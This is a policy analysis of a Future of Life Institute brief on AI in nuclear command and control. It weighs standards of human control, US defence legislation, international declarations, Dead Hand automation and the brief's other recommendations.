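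The 2025 war between India and Pakistan suggests where a fake video might cause escalation. India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during the fighting, according to Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). After a real attack, a fake video of much heavier damage would be easy to believe. Pakistani commanders could check with the site, but the public could not, and public anger might make it harder for leaders to back down. Fakes also make it easier to doubt genuine messages, such as an assurance that a strike was a mistake.

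### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for the claim that ISR could cause escalation by making a state fear that AI can expose its arsenal. Chinese experts have written about this fear, and the Cold War "gaps" show that a mistaken belief can be enough. The evidence that AI could expose a whole arsenal is much weaker. The cyberattack route is the next best supported, because AI's hacking ability has clearly improved and Stuxnet reached isolated systems, but the step from an intrusion to nuclear use remains hypothetical. The disinformation route has the least support. Fakes have fooled leaders, but the brief's scenario requires leaders to ignore or lack sensor data of their own.

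A ban on AI in NC3 would prevent the poisoning of AI systems there but leave the rest of these dangers in place. An essay in Foreign Affairs sensibly urges governments to keep humans in control of early warning, because AI can hallucinate and adversaries can spoof it. But human control of early warning or launch would not remove any of the three dangers, because each can work by frightening or deceiving the person in charge.

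## Human control and the other recommendations

Chaudhry and Klein's first request is for human control of nuclear decisions, and they mean something more demanding by it than most governments do.

### Three standards, one case

A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve the final decision, whatever machines did before it. The brief's standard, meaningful human control, also requires people to control each earlier step and to understand the AI's criteria. For weapons in general, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

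Suppose an AI system detects what looks like a missile launch, estimates that it is an attack and drafts a retaliatory strike, which the president approves four minutes later. This keeps a human in the loop. It may also satisfy the Pentagon's directive, which leaves open how much human judgment is appropriate and covers only weapon systems, which may not include software that advises a president. But it fails the brief's standard because no human controlled any step before the president's approval.

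Passing would require officers to check the detection against another sensor, analysts to form their own view of the enemy's intentions, and planners to write the strike options. US nuclear command is already supposed to work roughly this way, so much of what Chaudhry and Klein recommend is meant to stop AI from displacing existing practice.

The Future of Life Institute's standard is stricter than it seems to notice. The institute says it is "nearly impossible" to determine how advanced AI systems reach their conclusions, but it also wants people to understand the criteria of every system in NC3. Together, these positions would keep the United States from using any advanced AI there, although the brief officially allows strict limits as an alternative to a ban. A large language model would fail the standard, though a simple program that discards radar tracks too slow to be missiles could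 pass.

Meeting the standard of meaningful human control also takes time. A president who launches on warning may have to decide before radar can confirm the attack, so it is hard to see how he could meet that standard.

Chaudhry and Klein also want this standard in law for every potentially lethal use of force. They object that the Pentagon's phrase could permit very little judgment in some operations, and that the department's leaders can change the directive whenever they like. Both complaints are fair, but the brief makes no exception for defences that must fire at incoming missiles within seconds, such as the automatic guns on warships. These defences can kill people by mistake, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 show, so the proposed law would seem to cover them. If a person had to control each step, the defences might not fire in time.

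### What Congress has done

In April 2023, seven months before the brief, a bipartisan group in Congress proposed a narrower version of this idea. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced a bill to bar the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous system that is not under meaningful human control. The bill did not become law.

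The defence act for fiscal 2025 contains a weaker provision, a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action. It does not ban any particular system. According to the advocacy group ARI, Congress used the fiscal 2026 act to set up a committee of senior Pentagon leaders and experts to study how advanced AI might develop and how far rivals have got. The committee may be useful, but studying AI does not restrict it.

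The most serious attempt so far is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 act, completed on 10 June 2026. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes it in detail. The draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, it keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which still had no clear definition, and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

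Still, the draft addresses part of the brief's complaint. A future defence secretary could rewrite the directive but not a statute. The draft would also make the phrase more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that the system record how it selected targets. It would not require people to understand why the system selects particular targets. Commanders would have to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, but an officer can be responsible for a decision she had no real way to check.

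The draft's nuclear ban would still allow what happened in the imaginary case, where the AI system detected the launch, assessed it and drafted the response, and the president made the decision. A separate bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June would have prohibited using AI for nuclear targeting, so it would probably have ruled out using AI to draft the strike, though not to detect or assess the launch. The committee did not include that ban. Its text largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

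The committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9, with Gillibrand among the opponents, but the bill then stalled. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records a vote of 50 to 46 on 14 July to begin debate, short of the 60 needed. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reports that the House passed its own version that month by 216 to 212. Congress had still not settled the bill on 12 November, when *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported a dispute over an unrelated provision. The launch ban was therefore not yet law, and it would have to survive negotiations between the two chambers.

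### What governments have promised each other

Governments have made similar promises to each other, in weaker form. In September 2024, 60 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul affirmed the principle of human control where AI is used in nuclear command. The Future of Life Institute notes in its 2025 framework that the United States, the United Kingdom and France signed. Russia and China, the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, did not. But in November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

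After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US and Chinese presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would cover conventional as well as nuclear weapons, as the brief's second recommendation does. But Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

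The Seoul document and the US–China statement are political declarations and are not legally binding. The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI, including one in late 2025 on AI in nuclear command, but these are also nonbinding recommendations.

These promises also require only a human in the loop, which is less than Chaudhry and Klein want. The president in the imaginary case would break none of them, because he kept control of the decision to use nuclear weapons in the only sense the governments have specified.

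### Can anyone check?

Even a stronger promise would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and visit facilities, but the Future of Life Institute concedes that algorithms are invisible, and that secrecy and rivalry make transparency about them unlikely any time soon.

How much verification matters depends on the purpose of the limit. If the United States keeps AI out of some part of NC3 because the AI would make mistakes, it benefits even if China can't verify the limit. But Chaudhry and Klein also expect limits to reassure adversaries, and the lack of verification is a much stronger objection to that claim. A Chinese planner who suspects the Pentagon of automating its warning system has little reason to change his mind because of a promise he can't check.

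### Why a state might want to automate

The brief describes automation as something commanders slide into because they fear the other side is faster. But a state might also choose it deliberately. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure that it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that Perimeter would monitor for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level official who operated the system.

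Even Perimeter had a human in the loop. The official would have had the power to launch but very little means of finding out what had happened, which illustrates why Chaudhry and Klein consider having a human in the loop an inadequate standard.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a dead hand of its own to deter an attack on Washington. Their argument deserves a fuller answer than the brief gives. A leader who knows that retaliation will happen even if he dies has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, so a dead hand could in principle make a mistaken launch less likely. However, submarines already provide much of this assurance, and a government can arrange in advance for surviving people to take over, as Britain does with its sealed letters. A dead hand would therefore give the United States rather little benefit while adding a new way for a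 nuclear war to start by accident. A state with a small arsenal and no reliable submarines might decide that the benefit is worth the risk.

Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about automation as a tool of aggression. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is not very believable, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The threat may become more credible if a machine will carry it out regardless. They tested this in a survey experiment with members of the UK parliament and the British public. In the scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down.

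The experiment's respondents considered a hypothetical crisis and could take the automation as given. A real aggressor would have to persuade its enemies that the machine existed and that nobody would switch it off at the last moment, so here the verification problem would hinder the aggressor. Even so, the experiment reveals a gap in the brief's case, because American restraint would not remove Russia's incentive to automate a threat and might not even affect it. If the finding holds outside surveys, it supports an international agreement but also gives reason to expect that some states would resist one.

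### Is human control enough?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, makes a different criticism, that human control is important but insufficient because AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. If leaders depend on assessments that AI produced, or have so little time that they must rely on AI, it is unclear what meaningful control would be.

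Chaudhry and Klein would probably agree with most of this, and they demand human control at each step to try to deal with it. But people cannot control a step if they do not know that AI is involved, as happened with the intelligence report on the Chinese ship. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's answer is for every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that include AI. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

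Such a review seems a sensible complement to the brief's proposals, and in practice it may have to come first. It also avoids the verification problem, since a government can examine its own systems without showing them to anyone else. But software changes quickly, so testing a program in January might reveal little about the version in use by December. The Nuclear Threat Initiative itself doubts whether older assumptions about testing and validation still apply.

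### The other recommendations

The brief's third recommendation is that the United States "formally renounce first strikes". In nuclear strategy, a first strike usually means an attack intended to disarm an opponent, but Chaudhry and Klein define it as starting a nuclear conflict at all, so they are proposing a no-first-use pledge. They argue that it would reduce tension and help an adversary recognise fake evidence of an American attack. That would only work if the adversary believed the pledge, and it is likely to doubt the pledge most in a crisis, when belief matters most. China has had such a pledge since 1964, and many American analysts doubt it.

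The United States has not made the pledge. The Senate committee's draft would authorise two new shorter-range nuclear weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). There has been more progress on the other half of the recommendation, better crisis hotlines. The channel for AI incidents announced in September 2026 is close to what Chaudhry and Klein asked for, but it is too new to know whether officials would use it in an emergency.

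Their fourth recommendation, on international leadership, has had mixed results. The United States joined the Seoul statement, but neither it nor any other nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose norms Chaudhry and Klein want the United States to reinforce. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, has expired.

Congress has moved some way towards the brief's fifth recommendation, on testing military AI before purchase. The Senate draft would set criteria for testing and evaluation and create a database of failures and near misses. It would give much of the work to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two thirds. A cut that large could leave the office without enough staff to do the testing the law would require.

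There is no comparable government programme for the sixth recommendation, research on the risks of AI in NC3. The committee that Congress created in the fiscal 2026 act will study advanced AI in general. Congress has also not established the licensing regime for civilian AI that Chaudhry and Klein call for at the end of the brief.

Governments have taken some steps similar to those the brief recommends, but this is poor evidence that the brief influenced them. Markey and his colleagues introduced their bill before the brief existed, and the Senate draft clearly comes from the bill by Reed and Coons.

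### The missing recommendation

Of these measures, only a hotline might give a president more time to decide. Taking missiles off launch-on-warning alert would also give more time, but the brief leaves out this proposal, which appeared in the Future of Life Institute's July primer.

A legal obstacle may explain the omission, although the brief does not mention it. US law already prohibits the government from lowering the alert level of its intercontinental missiles, and the Senate committee's draft would reinforce the prohibition. Congress would have to repeal it before crews could make the missiles slower to fire.

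A president could probably take a more modest step without Congress by keeping the missiles ready but adopting a policy of not launching them on warning alone. This would need no hardware changes, and it would leave time for the checks that meaningful human control requires. However, a real attack might destroy the silo missiles before they were launched. Chaudhry and Klein may have thought that risk too great, but they should have discussed the policy, because their main recommendation is hard to carry out without it.

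### FLI's work since the brief

FLI helped fund the dialogue that led to its February 2025 framework. Between 2022 and 2024, experts from the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom met at four roundtables, the last in Geneva in December 2024.

The framework is better than the brief in several respects. It acknowledges that AI could give leaders more time by doing an analyst's work faster. It also restores the July primer's idea, dropped by Chaudhry and Klein, that where AI helps detect threats, there should be another source of information to compare it with. It calls for an air gap (no network connection) between the launch command and the systems that provide warning and advice. In the imaginary case, these two rules would have stopped the president from relying on a single system's detection and kept an error or intrusion in that system from reaching the launch command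 directly.

The framework also addresses dangers that limits on American NC3 could not. The five states would promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or poison each other's data. They would then jointly declare human responsibility for nuclear decisions, including for the systems that support them, which goes further than the 2024 US–China statement. The five have not adopted the framework, and the Future of Life Institute lists many reasons they might struggle to agree, starting with the conflict between transparency and national security. This document, too, omits taking missiles off alert.

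The institute also funded the February 2025 meeting of nuclear and AI specialists that led to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), and was a partner in the follow-up roundtable a year later. There, the federation asked participants to consider how AI tools could reduce nuclear risks as well as increase them.
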